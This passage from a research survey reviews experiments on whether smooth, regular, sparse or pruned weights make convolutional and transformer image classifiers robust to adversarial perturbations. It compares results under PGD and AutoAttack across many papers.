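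On ImageNet, the standard networks came from timm and were trained with their own recipes. The recipe alone can matter. Gavrikov and colleagues found that modern training recipes made early layers more critical and later ones less so, even without adversarial training.

The ImageNet comparison also leaves out important layers. Gavrikov and Keuper excluded the first layer because its kernels are larger than 3×3, although they expected it to behave like the first layer on CIFAR. The smooth first-layer kernels of Chen and colleagues' robust AlexNet suggest otherwise, though training with ℓ2 attacks may explain that smoothness. In a ResNet-50, 3×3 kernels hold only about 44% of the weights. Most of the rest are in 1×1 convolutions, which have no spatial shape. Gavrikov and colleagues found these convolutions to be generally more critical.

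### Later studies and vision transformers

No later survey of robust weights on this scale appears to exist. The comparison by Wei and colleagues came a year later but was much smaller.

There also appears to be no survey of the weights of robust vision transformers. Kernel smoothness would apply to only a small part of such a network. ViT-B16, a common design, cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and applies the same set of filters to each. These embedding filters have a spatial layout, but they hold only about 0.7% of the network's 86 million weights. The weights in the attention and fully connected layers that follow have no spatial neighbours.

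Research on robust transformers has mostly examined how they process images internally. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) compares attention maps, which show the parts of an image that each attention head draws on. In the last block of a standard transformer, the heads' maps were mostly sparse and similar. After adversarial training, different heads responded to different parts of the image. This resembles the greater variety among robust kernels, but attention maps depend on the image as well as the weights. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) also studies the internal processing of networks fine-tuned on common perturbations such as blur.

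The closest work on weights is *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022). They trained ViT-B16 on ImageNet with different mixtures of clean and adversarial images and plotted the 28 leading principal shapes of the embedding filters. Training on only clean or only adversarial images gave mainly black-and-white patterns in one case and more colourful ones in the other, but the caption gives the same setting for both, so it does not establish which came from adversarial training. Mixed training also produced circles and stars, which were absent in both of these cases.

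They also plotted three networks whose adversarial training had failed, leaving them with no robustness. In each, some of the leading shapes were degenerate.

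## Experiments that make kernels smoother or more regular

If smooth kernels make a network robust, then smoothing the kernels of a fragile network should make it more robust. Researchers have tested this by editing trained networks and by changing the training. Smoother kernels helped standard networks resist very small perturbations, but on their own gave little protection against perturbations of the usual size. When combined with adversarial training, they typically raised robust accuracy by no more than two or three points.

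### A robust network built by hand

Mądry and colleagues ran one such test with the hand-built digit networks mentioned earlier. These networks copied the threshold filters and other patterns of the robust networks without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled them on every test image, even though threshold filters can mask the gradients that PGD uses. Mądry and colleagues do not report the thresholds and biases they chose, and other values might have worked better, so the failure doesn't show that the patterns are useless.

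### Smoothing the first layer of a trained network

Wang and colleagues tested smoothness directly, after seeing smoother first-layer kernels in their adversarially trained network. They took networks that had finished training and replaced each first-layer weight with

$$w'_{i,j} = w_{i,j} + \rho \sum_{(h,k)\in \mathcal N(i,j)} w_{h,k}$$

Here 𝒩(i, j) is the set of eight positions surrounding (i, j), and ρ sets the strength of the smoothing. For positions outside the kernel, the rule uses the nearest border weight.

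With ρ = 1, each new weight is the sum of the 3×3 block centered on the old one. For the spike kernel, every such block contains the central 1 once, so all nine weights become 1. The checkerboard kernel also becomes flat, with every weight equal to 1/3. The vertical edge detector keeps its pattern, but its weights change from −1, 0 and 1 to −6, 0 and 6.

The rule therefore enlarges kernels as well as smoothing them. It multiplies a kernel's response to constant brightness by 1 + 8ρ, or nine at ρ = 1. Wang and colleagues did not scale the kernels back down or retrain the later layers, which had learned to work with the original kernels. Any change in accuracy could come from the larger scale as well as from the smoothness.

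The rule was applied to two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. The smallest budget, 0.03, is about the same as the 8/255 used in the adversarial training.

| Training | ρ | Clean images | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.06 | PGD, 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Standard | 0.25 | 74.3% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
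| Standard | 1 | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial | 0 | 70.7% | 40.3% | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| Adversarial | 0.25 | 66.7% | 35.2% | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 63.8% | 33.7% | 17.5% | 13.1% |

Smoothing raised the standard network's accuracy under PGD from 0.3% to 8.6% but lowered its clean accuracy by 22.5 points. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a network that gives the same answer for every image would do better, scoring 10% under any attack. Wang and colleagues point out that at a budget of 0.09 the smoothed network beats the adversarially trained one, by 7.8% to 3.8%, but both of these scores are also below 10%.

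Even the 8.6% may be too high. Tripling the budget lowered it only to 7.8%, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 40.3% to 3.8%. A larger budget should let the attack succeed on more images, so PGD may have been failing for some other reason, such as gradient masking. The enlarged kernels could cause such masking. Wang and colleagues treat batch normalisation as optional, so their basic network probably lacks it, and larger first-layer weights would then make its outputs more extreme, which can reduce the gradient to zero. A gradient-free attack would have helped settle this, but they report only PGD and the one-step attack.

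Smoothing the adversarially trained network's kernels lowered its accuracy at the perturbation budget used in training, at every smoothing strength tested. Smoothing improved accuracy only at larger budgets, and at a budget of 0.09 the smoothed network was only slightly more accurate than always guessing the same class.

The same rule smoothed the first layers of the two fully smoothed networks, and their clean accuracies are almost equal, but under PGD at 0.03 one has 33.7% accuracy and the other 8.6%. Most of that difference probably comes from the later layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that robust networks tend to have smooth kernels but that "the reverse is not always true".

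### Penalising fine detail during training

Editing a finished network gives the later layers no chance to adapt. Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization*, avoided this problem by encouraging smooth kernels throughout training. They write each kernel as a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns from the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. For a 3×3 kernel there are nine patterns, and up to a constant factor they are

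$$V_{i,j}(m,n) = \cos\!\Big[\frac{\pi i}{3}\big(m+\tfrac12\big)\Big]\cos\!\Big[\frac{\pi j}{3}\big(n+\tfrac12\big)\Big], \qquad i,j,m,n \in \{0,1,2\}$$

The pattern with i = j = 0 is constant, and the patterns alternate faster as i and j increase. Training adjusts the patterns' nine coefficients instead of the kernel's nine weights. One part of a penalty discourages large coefficients on the highest-frequency patterns, and a second part applies when the next-lowest frequencies outweigh the constant pattern.

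By default, the penalty covers only the first third of the layers. Lukasik and colleagues chose this after comparing standard and adversarially trained versions of EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network. Adversarial training shifted the first layers towards low frequencies early in training but made no obvious difference to the deeper layers.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. The perturbation budget is 1/255 for networks without adversarial training and 8/255 for those with it.

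| Network | Standard training | Standard, with penalty | Adversarial training | Adversarial, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 10.8% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 36.5% |
| ResNet-9 | 37.5% | 44.8% | 0.0% | 40.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 45.5% | 53.5% | 34.0% | 36.8% |

The gains without adversarial training look real. Rewriting the kernels as wave patterns without the penalty left ResNet-20 at 12.0%, so the penalty is responsible for most of its improvement. The penalty lowered clean accuracy by less than a point. Even the worst settings tested gained 14.2 points. The gain grew with the strength of the attack, from 2.6 points under a one-step attack to 13.5 under 40-step PGD and 18.4 under AutoAttack. If the penalty had only masked gradients, we would expect the gain to shrink under stronger attacks.

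But 1/255 is an eighth of the usual budget, and the benefit depends heavily on the data. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 rose from 1.2% to 5.6%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ResNet-9 gained less than a percentage point. On full ImageNet, the networks without adversarial training scored zero under AutoAttack at 1/255, with or without the penalty.

Adding the penalty to adversarial training improved ResNet-20 by 0.4 points and EfficientNet-B0 by 2.7. A second way of implementing the wave patterns lowered ResNet-20's score slightly, to 35.6%. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 rose from 22.3% to 24.3% at a budget of 4/255, but this was a single run.

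The 40-point gain for ResNet-9 is a poor measure of how much robustness smooth kernels add when adversarial training works. Lukasik and colleagues used a one-step attack for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and without the penalty ResNet-9 scored 52.8% under 40-step PGD but zero under AutoAttack. They attribute this to overfitting to the training attack. The penalty evidently prevented this training failure, which is useful.

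### Smoothing random kernels

Another way to control smoothness is to fix the kernels instead of training them. In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) split each convolution into small spatial kernels that process each channel separately and a 1×1 layer that then mixes the channels. They froze the spatial kernels at their random starting values and trained only the mixing. These networks were nearly as accurate on clean images as fully trained ones, and the ResNets among them were more robust to weak attacks.

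They then smoothed the random kernels in a ConvMixer, a convolutional network that keeps its grids the same size throughout. This raised accuracy under their largest attack by a relative 25% or more, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Because they set the kernels themselves, this is good evidence that smoothness can help when little else changes.

Smoothness evidently isn't the main factor, however. The kernels that a ConvMixer learns in ordinary training already concentrate on low frequencies, so if smoothness mattered most, they should have been more robust than random kernels. Cazenavette and colleagues conclude that learned kernels are fragile for a different reason, and suggest that they may exploit statistical shortcuts in the data.

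The attacks were also very weak. In the ResNet tests, the budget was 1/255 and PGD took only two steps, because more steps made the attack "too strong for good comparisons". Presumably none of the networks was very accurate against ordinary PGD. Random kernels lost their advantage over learned ones when both kinds of network were trained on one-step attacks.

No one appears to have tested kernel smoothing under AutoAttack in 2025 or 2026, so the results of Lukasik and colleagues remain the best evidence. Stalder and colleagues combine added noise with bilateral filters, which smooth a signal while preserving its sharp edges, so the resulting robustness can't be credited to smoothing alone.

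### Smoothing the signal instead of the kernels

A network can also lose fine detail between its convolutions, whatever its kernels look like. Convolutional networks shrink their grids several times, often by keeping only every second value in each direction. This can make fine patterns appear as false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. To reduce aliasing, low-pass layers remove some of the fine detail before the grid shrinks.

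Lukasik and colleagues compared several of these layers with their own kernel penalty, using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The budget was again 1/255.

| Method | Clean images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 91.3% | 10.8% |
| FLC pooling | 91.5% | 8.5% |
| Wavelet pooling | 89.9% | 13.8% |
| Blur pooling | 89.9% | 15.6% |
| Adaptive blur pooling | 89.5% | 18.2% |
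| Kernel penalty | 90.5% | 29.1% |

FLC (frequency low cut) pooling works in the frequency domain and aims to remove aliasing completely. It made ResNet-20 slightly less robust and changed the robustness of the other two networks by about a point or less. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) modifies FLC pooling to remove a further artefact and reports better robustness without adversarial training. Grabinski's dissertation on both methods reports that robust networks show less aliasing than standard ones and that the new layers make adversarial training more stable. Removing fine detail seems to help some networks, but the benefit does not reliably grow as more is removed.

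Bu, Huang and Cui (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, let the network learn how strongly to favour coarse patterns. After each stage of the network, their module splits a channel x into a low-frequency part x̂ and the remainder, and outputs

$$\alpha\,\hat x + (1-\alpha)(x-\hat x)$$

The network learns an α between 0.5 and 1 for each channel. Extracting x̂ has the same effect as passing the channel through one large, smooth, fixed kernel, so the module is closely related to kernel smoothing.

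Bu and colleagues tested the module only together with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, it raised ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.4% to 49.3% but lowered its accuracy on clean images by 2.2 points. It raised WideResNet-34-10's accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.4% to 51.9%.

Even these small gains may not come mainly from the low frequencies. When α is 0.5, the module halves all frequencies, low and high alike. Bu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with α fixed at 0.5 and measured 53.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Accuracy was 54.2% with α fixed at 1, which removes the high-frequency part completely, and 54.8% when α was learned. In a separate test, narrowing the low-pass filter raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 50.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.6% to 80.3%.

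Frequency regularisation is even less closely related to smooth kernels, despite its name. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, add a term to adversarial training that compares the network's class scores f for a clean image x and its attacked version x′:

$$\lambda\,\big\|\mathcal F(f(x)) - \mathcal F(f(x'))\big\|_1$$

The Fourier transform 𝓕 acts on the class scores, not on the image or a kernel. The order of the classes is arbitrary, so high frequencies in the scores don't correspond to fine detail. The term mainly rewards the network for giving similar scores to both versions of the image.

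They also average the network's weights over the last part of training and describe this as smoothing the kernels over time. This averaging does not necessarily make neighbouring weights more alike. The table shows their results for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All the networks were adversarially trained, so the gain without adversarial training is unknown.

| Added to adversarial training | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
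|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 86.2% | 55.2% | 52.3% |
| Frequency term | 80.6% | 59.5% | 52.1% |
| Both | 81.1% | 60.1% | 54.4% |

The frequency term scored 4.3 points higher than weight averaging under PGD but 0.2 points lower under AutoAttack. It also scored 4.5 points higher than plain adversarial training under PGD, where plain training reached 55.0%, but most of that advantage does not seem to carry over to stronger attacks.

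### Keeping singular values near one

Parseval networks have regular weights in a different sense, because their training keeps the singular values of each weight matrix close to 1, which limits how much a layer can enlarge a perturbation. After every ordinary training step, Cisse and colleagues apply a second update to each hidden layer:

$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta\, W W^{\top} W$$

This update changes each singular value σ to σ + βσ(1 − σ²), so values above 1 shrink and values below 1 grow. The constant β is small (0.0003 on CIFAR-10), and the correction builds up over many steps. The skip connections of a residual network could still enlarge a perturbation by adding signals, so the full method replaces each sum with a weighted average.

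Cisse and colleagues used only the one-step attack and reported its size as a signal-to-noise ratio, 20 log₁₀(‖x‖₂/‖δ‖₂), where x is the image and δ is the perturbation. At a ratio of 40, the perturbation's L2 norm is 1% of the image's, and at 33 it is 2.2%. If the ratio refers to raw pixel values, 33 corresponds to changing each value by roughly 3/255 in an image of medium brightness.

The table gives their results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10.

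| Training | Weights | Clean images | Ratio 40 | Ratio 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 95.6% | 76.6% | 67.2% |
| Standard | Singular values near 1 | 95.8% | 78.8% | 61.4% |
| Standard | Full Parseval method | 96.3% | 81.8% | 69.1% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | 95.5% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| Adversarial | Full Parseval method | 96.1% | 86.9% | 84.5% |

Without adversarial training, the full method raised accuracy by 5.1 points against the smaller perturbation and 1.9 against the larger one. Controlling the singular values alone raised it by 2.2 points against the smaller perturbation but lowered it by 5.8 against the larger, so the weighted averages matter too. With adversarial training, the full method changed accuracy by less than half a point against either perturbation. On CIFAR-100, at a ratio of 33, it lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 51.8% to 39.6%.

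These results can't establish robustness to stronger attacks. A standard network kept 67.2% accuracy at the largest budget in the table, although the accuracy of standard networks usually falls almost to zero under PGD at 8/255.

Cisse and colleagues also compared how the networks represent images, using fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they counted the dimensions needed to capture 99% of the variation in its activations. In the third hidden layer, this was 0.5% of the available dimensions after standard training, 0.4% after adversarial training and 82% in the Parseval network. The Parseval and adversarially trained networks were about equally robust to the one-step attack, so networks with very different internal structure can be similarly robust, at least against this weak attack.

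## Experiments that make weights sparser or smaller

Making a network's weights sparser or smaller has not, by itself, produced much robustness at the usual perturbation budgets. The main exception is a set of experiments that used attacked images to guide which weights to remove. Adversarially trained networks can often lose 90% or more of their weights, but their robust accuracy usually falls faster than their clean accuracy.

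### Sparse or small weights without adversarial training

*Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* reports that moderate sparsity makes nonlinear networks more robust, while too much makes them less robust. Such a gain can be too small to show up in the usual tests. For example, if pruning doubled the smallest perturbation that fools a network on a typical image from 0.5/255 to 1/255, an attacker allowed perturbations of up to 8/255 would still fool it.

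In *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Langenberg and colleagues penalised the nuclear norm of the weight matrices (the sum of their singular values) to favour low rank, and added penalties that favour sparse weights. Robustness improved significantly, most of all in convolutional networks, but remained lower than with adversarial training.

The improvement may come from shrinking the largest singular values rather than from lowering the rank. The nuclear-norm penalty does both, because it pushes every non-zero singular value down at the same rate. If a matrix has one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, lowering all of them by 1 reduces the rank from 100 to 1, but it also cuts the largest singular value by 10%, and that value limits how much the layer can enlarge a perturbation. When Goldblum and colleagues removed only the small singular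 values from adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy fell slightly.

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, make the case for smaller weights. Their simplest test is a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Shrinking all of its weights and its bias by the same factor would change none of its answers, so weight decay can help only by turning the weight vector in a different direction. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖₂² and the logistic loss, training settles where

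$$\lambda w = \mathbb{E}\big[\,s\,y\,x\,\big], \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,y(w\cdot x)}}$$

Here s is how strongly an example influences the weights. If the weights are large, s is almost zero for most examples, and a few images near the decision boundary determine the direction of w. If weight decay keeps the weights tiny, s is close to 1/2 for every example, and w points along the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7. Those averages barely differ near the edge of the image, so an attacker gains little by changing the pixels there.

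The table gives their results as accuracy, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 and a one-step attack, which is all a linear classifier requires.

| Training | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, from Goodfellow and colleagues | 98.4% | 1% |
| ℓ2 weight decay, starting from the class averages | 96% | 41% |
| Strong ℓ2 weight decay, random start | about 96% | 36% |
| Strong ℓ1 penalty, random start | about 96% | 57% |

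A classifier that always outputs "7" would score about 50% under any attack, so only the ℓ1 penalty beats guessing, and only slightly. The linear theory predicts its advantage over ℓ2 decay against an ℓ∞ attack. Making the ℓ1 penalty about ten times stronger raised accuracy under attack to 75%. Galloway and colleagues still prefer ℓ2 decay because they worry that a high score against one attack can come from overfitting to that attack.

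They also object that adversarial training shifts every example towards the boundary by a fixed amount, including examples that lie closer to the boundary than the budget, whereas weight decay rescales the loss. This objection is fair for large budgets, but the evidence for weight decay in deeper networks is weak. The ℓ2 penalty that Shen and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 helped against PGD but not against the Carlini–Wagner attack.

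Two papers from 2026 make claims for sparse networks but provide little evidence about adversarial robustness. Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, trained image classifiers with only 1% of the possible connections in three of their four layers. The abstract mentions an "adversarial attack", but the tests the paper lists delete connections or alter weights without changing the images. Deleting the 1% to 5% of connections with the largest weights ruined the networks.

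A network that resists changes to the image does not necessarily tolerate damage to its weights, and the two properties can conflict. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) set random weights to zero in small digit-recognition networks without retraining them. The adversarially trained networks lost accuracy sooner than the standard ones.

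*Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) compares a weight's gradients on different kinds of image, such as photographs and sketches, and tends to remove the weight if the gradients disagree in sign. The abstract claims greater robustness to adversarial perturbations, but the list of contributions mentions only natural corruptions. The pruning rule doesn't involve an attack, so the claim of adversarial robustness needs testing with a strong one.

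### Robust sub-networks inside fragile networks

In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) achieved much more robustness by removing weights, because they used attacked images to choose which ones to remove. HYDRA gives every weight an importance score, which starts out proportional to the weight. The network classifies each batch using only the weights with the highest scores. Gradient descent then adjusts all the scores to lower the loss on attacked images, so a removed weight can come back. The weights stay fixed during this search.

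They applied the search to a VGG-16 with standard training, which had 95.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% under PGD. The search deleted half of the network's weights and left the rest unchanged. The resulting network had 43.5% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack at 8/255, compared with 51.9% for an adversarially trained VGG-16.

This result isn't evidence that sparsity creates robustness, because the search is itself adversarial training that adjusts a mask instead of the weights. A useful control would be a mask of the same size chosen with clean images. Sehwag and colleagues made one, and it kept 95.0% clean accuracy, but they do not report its accuracy under attack.

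Searching for a mask can give a network some robustness even when its weights are random. In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) tested RST, which never trains the weights. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy under AutoAttack was 27.0% on VGG-16 and 14.3% on ResNet-18, although their CIFAR-10 reproductions of RST fell about 15 points short of the published results.

### Pruning a wide network or training a narrow one

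Ye and colleagues pruned networks during adversarial training. Their method, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), keeps a sparse copy z of each layer's weights θ and a running total u of the gap between them. It repeats three steps:

$$\theta \leftarrow \arg\min_\theta\; L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\|\theta - z + u\|_2^2, \qquad z \leftarrow \Pi_S(\theta+u), \qquad u \leftarrow u + \theta - z$$

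The first step trains the weights θ on attacked images while pulling them towards the sparse copy, with a strength set by ρ. The second makes a new copy by keeping the largest entries of θ + u and setting the rest to zero. The third adds the remaining difference between the weights and the new copy to u, so a weight that stays far from its copy is pulled harder in the next round. The entries can be single weights or whole filters.

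Their smallest digit network has two filters in its first layer and four in its second. After adversarial training from scratch, its accuracy was 11.35% with or without an attack. This is exactly the share of ones in the MNIST test set, so the network almost certainly classified every image as a 1. A network four times as wide, pruned filter by filter to the same size, reached 96.22% accuracy on clean images and 89.41% under PGD. Pruning had lowered both accuracies by about two percentage points.

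The smallest network can evidently be robust, because the pruned network of Ye and colleagues is robust and has just as many filters in each layer. Training from scratch fails to find the right weights. Ye and colleagues say instead that the smallest network lacks the capacity for robustness, though they do identify 11.35% accuracy as a saddle point, where training stalls even though better solutions exist. They tried seven ways of setting the initial weights, with several optimisers and ten random seeds. Only two combinations got past the saddle point, and they did much worse than the pruned network. Initialising the smallest network with weights from a wider one didn't help either.

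This also complicates the capacity explanation for the weight histograms, because a robust network may need some of its weights only during training.

On CIFAR-10, a narrow ResNet does learn from scratch, and pruning helps less. The table compares networks trained at each width with networks pruned from a full ResNet-18.

| Width | Clean, from scratch | PGD, from scratch | Clean, pruned | PGD, pruned |
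|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 57.2% | 34.4% | 64.2% | 38.0% |
| 1/8 | 71.2% | 42.5% | 71.8% | 42.9% |
| 1/4 | 77.4% | 45.0% | 78.9% | 47.2% |
| 1/2 | 77.3% | 47.3% | 81.8% | 48.0% |
| Full | 82.7% | 49.3% | – | – |

At every width, pruned networks are more accurate under PGD than networks trained from scratch, by 0.4 to 3.6 points, but they never beat the full network. Halving the width removes about three quarters of the weights and lowers this accuracy by 1.3 points. On digits, however, some pruned networks did better than the wide networks they came from, by up to 0.8 points. So sparsity can help an adversarially trained network a little, but it usually does limited harm.

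### How much can go before robustness falls

Sehwag and colleagues measured the effect of sparsity most directly by training a small VGG network from scratch at several sparsity levels. With 75% of the weights missing, the network kept 92% of its original clean accuracy, 79% of its robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255, and 74% at a budget of 8/255. Larger networks lost robust accuracy more slowly as sparsity increased, but still faster than they lost clean accuracy.

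Removing weights after training reduces accuracy much less. The table lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD, for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The unpruned network scored 82.7% and 51.9%.

| Method | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA, then retraining | 80.5 / 49.5 | 78.9 / 48.7 | 73.2 / 41.7 |
| Smallest weights removed, then retraining | 78.8 / 47.7 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 63.2 / 34.1 |
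| Sparse network trained from scratch | 74.7 / 45.6 | 71.5 / 42.3 | 34.4 / 24.6 |

With 99% of its weights removed, the HYDRA network keeps 89% of its clean accuracy and 80% of its robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the unpruned network scored 48.3% and the one with 95% of its weights removed scored 44.8%. The gap is similar under PGD, so gradient masking in the unpruned network does not explain the loss of robust accuracy.

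HYDRA removed some large weights and kept some small ones, and it did better than removing the smallest weights. Small weights are therefore not always dispensable, which matters when reading a histogram of weights. Pruning sometimes raised the share of images with a proven correct answer. In one small CIFAR-10 network, removing 90% of the weights raised this share from 45.5% to 46.1% at a perturbation budget of 2/255. This fits the suggestion by Croce and colleagues that sparse layers make guarantees easier to obtain.

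Networks with more spare capacity for their task can lose more of their weights without losing much robustness. Removing 90% of the weights lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.3 points for a very wide WideResNet-28-10, but by 2.0 points for a narrower WideResNet-28-4. On ImageNet, removing 95% of a ResNet-50's weights lowered its accuracy under PGD with a budget of 4/255 from 32.0% to 21.4%. On MNIST, by contrast, Dangarikar and Merkel removed up to 80% of the weights from adversarially trained networks, and after retraining, accuracy under PGD stayed between 89.6% and 92.3%. This isn't surprising, given how few first-layer weights the robust digit networks of Mądry and colleagues used. However, Dangarikar and Merkel tested their networks only with gradient attacks.

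Later methods have improved these figures, mostly by modest amounts. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a tiny change in importance scores can swap many weights in and out of the mask. At each step, it first shifts the scores in the direction that raises the loss on attacked images, then updates them using the gradient at the shifted point. This favours masks that still work when the scores change slightly.

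They added S2AP to HYDRA and to another pruning method, HARP, and tested the pruned networks with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points in 23 of 24 combinations of network, method and sparsity. A small vision transformer gained a little over a point at sparsities of 20% to 50%. Results on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, were erratic. For one WideResNet pruned with HYDRA, S2AP lowered robust accuracy by 5.1 points at 95% sparsity and raised it by 11.2 points at 99%.

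The choice of mask matters less after retraining. In a VGG-16 pruned to 99% sparsity with HARP, robust accuracy before retraining was 36.4% with S2AP's mask and 24.2% with the original mask. Retraining reduced this gap from 12.2 points to 0.7. Some of the remaining gap may not come from the mask, because S2AP also changes the retraining to make the network resist small changes in its weights.

### Why pruning studies disagree

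Dangarikar and Merkel report that some researchers find that heavy pruning destroys robustness, while others find that pruning improves it, even to the level of adversarial training. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers removed, whether they then trained the network on attacked images, and how strongly they attacked it.

Removing whole filters reduces robustness far more than removing individual weights. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the smallest half of VGG-16's filters, accuracy under PGD fell from 51% to 34.7%, about the same as when they removed 99% of the network's individual weights. Ye and colleagues likewise found that pruning individual weights preserved robustness best and pruning filters worst.

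Robustness also depends on how the zeros are distributed across layers. Piras, Pintor and colleagues removed the smallest 99% of the weights in every layer of a ResNet-18, which left 30.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. When they instead varied the percentage removed from each layer, using a formula that takes little compute, accuracy was 37.0%. Two studies can therefore report the same overall sparsity for networks that differ substantially in robustness.

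Piras, Pintor and colleagues sorted 26 pruning methods by whether they prune before, during or after the main training. This timing does not separate good methods from bad ones. The two strongest on CIFAR-10 were HARP, which prunes afterwards, and FlyingBird, which prunes and regrows weights during training. The training that accompanies the pruning seems to matter more. HARP and another method, PwoA, started from the same robust ResNet-18, which had 49.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. At 99% sparsity, that accuracy was 45.5% with HARP and 29.0% with PwoA. HARP retrains on attacked images, whereas PwoA trains the pruned network to imitate the unpruned one. The two methods also differ in how they choose which weights to remove, so the gap can't be attributed to retraining alone.

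Weak attacks explain some of the most optimistic claims about pruning. Piras, Pintor and colleagues describe a study, apparently one of those behind the disagreement, that found pruning helpful without adversarial training. That study tested only structured pruning, which removes whole units such as filters, and attacked the networks with a single gradient step. Such an attack can make even a standard network look partly robust.

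The problem extends to adversarially trained networks. Only nine of the 26 papers used AutoAttack. The published PGD scores that the benchmark could compare with its own AutoAttack scores at similar sparsities were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher. Those errors are larger than many of the differences that the papers report between methods. The ranking of methods can also change with the perturbation budget. Of the three leading methods, HARP was the most robust to small perturbations, FlyingBird to perturbations near 8/255, and HYDRA to larger ones.

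### A sparse update is not a sparse network

In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) measured the sparsity of the gradients rather than of the weights. They took ViT-B, a vision transformer with 85.2 million weights that had already learned to classify clean images, and trained it adversarially on CIFAR-10. For each weight, they added up the size of its gradient on attacked images. The top 5% of the weights accounted for 67.7% of the total.

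They then trained only those weights, chosen after one epoch of adversarial training, and froze the rest. The trained weights made up 3.6% of the network, because they searched only the attention and feed-forward layers and left some weights out. The network reached 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 41.2% when every weight was trained, but its clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower. Two other transformers trained this way scored 2 to 3 points lower under AutoAttack than with full training. Accuracy under PGD depended heavily on which weights were trained. It was 44.4% with the original selection, 25.4% with the 5% that had the largest gradients on clean images, and 11.9% with a random 5%.

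None of this makes the network's weights sparse. If θ₀ stands for the weights before adversarial training, the final weights are

$$\theta = \theta_0 + m \odot \Delta$$

where Δ is the change and the mask m is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for the others. The change m ⊙ Δ is mostly zeros, but θ is not, because each frozen weight keeps its old value. If a layer has 100 weights of 0.1 and training changes five of them to 0.2, the update is 95% zeros and the layer has no zeros at all.

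Weights with large adversarial gradients also weren't especially likely to be large. Of the 5% of weights with the largest adversarial gradients, only 5.3% were also among the 5% largest weights, about what chance would give. Gradient size also depends partly on how the weights are scaled, which can be arbitrary. In a transformer's attention layers, multiplying the value weights and biases by ten and dividing the output weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged, but the gradients of the value weights shrink tenfold and those of the output weights grow tenfold. Some of the concentration could therefore reflect differences in scale between layers.

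Wang, Ding and Wang deleted the 5% of weights with the highest gradients from the fully trained network, and accuracy under PGD fell from 43.6% to 3.7%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 85.0% to 29.8%, so the classifier needs these weights for more than robustness. Showing that robustness needs few weights would require deleting the other 95%, which they did not try. Deleting a random 10% of the weights cut accuracy under PGD to 32.2%, but a random 10% includes about a tenth of the high-gradient weights.

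## Whether weight statistics can predict robustness

A weight pattern that does not cause robustness could still help predict it, and a reliable predictor would save a lot of computation. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* that running AutoAttack on their roughly 1,300 networks would take at least a year on six graphics processors. No statistic calculated from the weights alone has reliably ranked networks by robust accuracy. The measures that do better also need images, often ones altered by an attack.

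### Recognising, ranking and exposing

Researchers could use a weight statistic to distinguish adversarially trained networks from standard ones, to rank adversarially trained networks by robustness, or to detect a defence that only looks robust. A statistic that works well for one of these tasks may be useless for another.

| Network | Training | Statistic | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Standard | 1.0 | 0% |
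| B | Standard | 1.1 | 2% |
| C | Standard | 1.2 | 1% |
| D | Adversarial | 3.0 | 52% |
| E | Adversarial | 3.2 | 48% |
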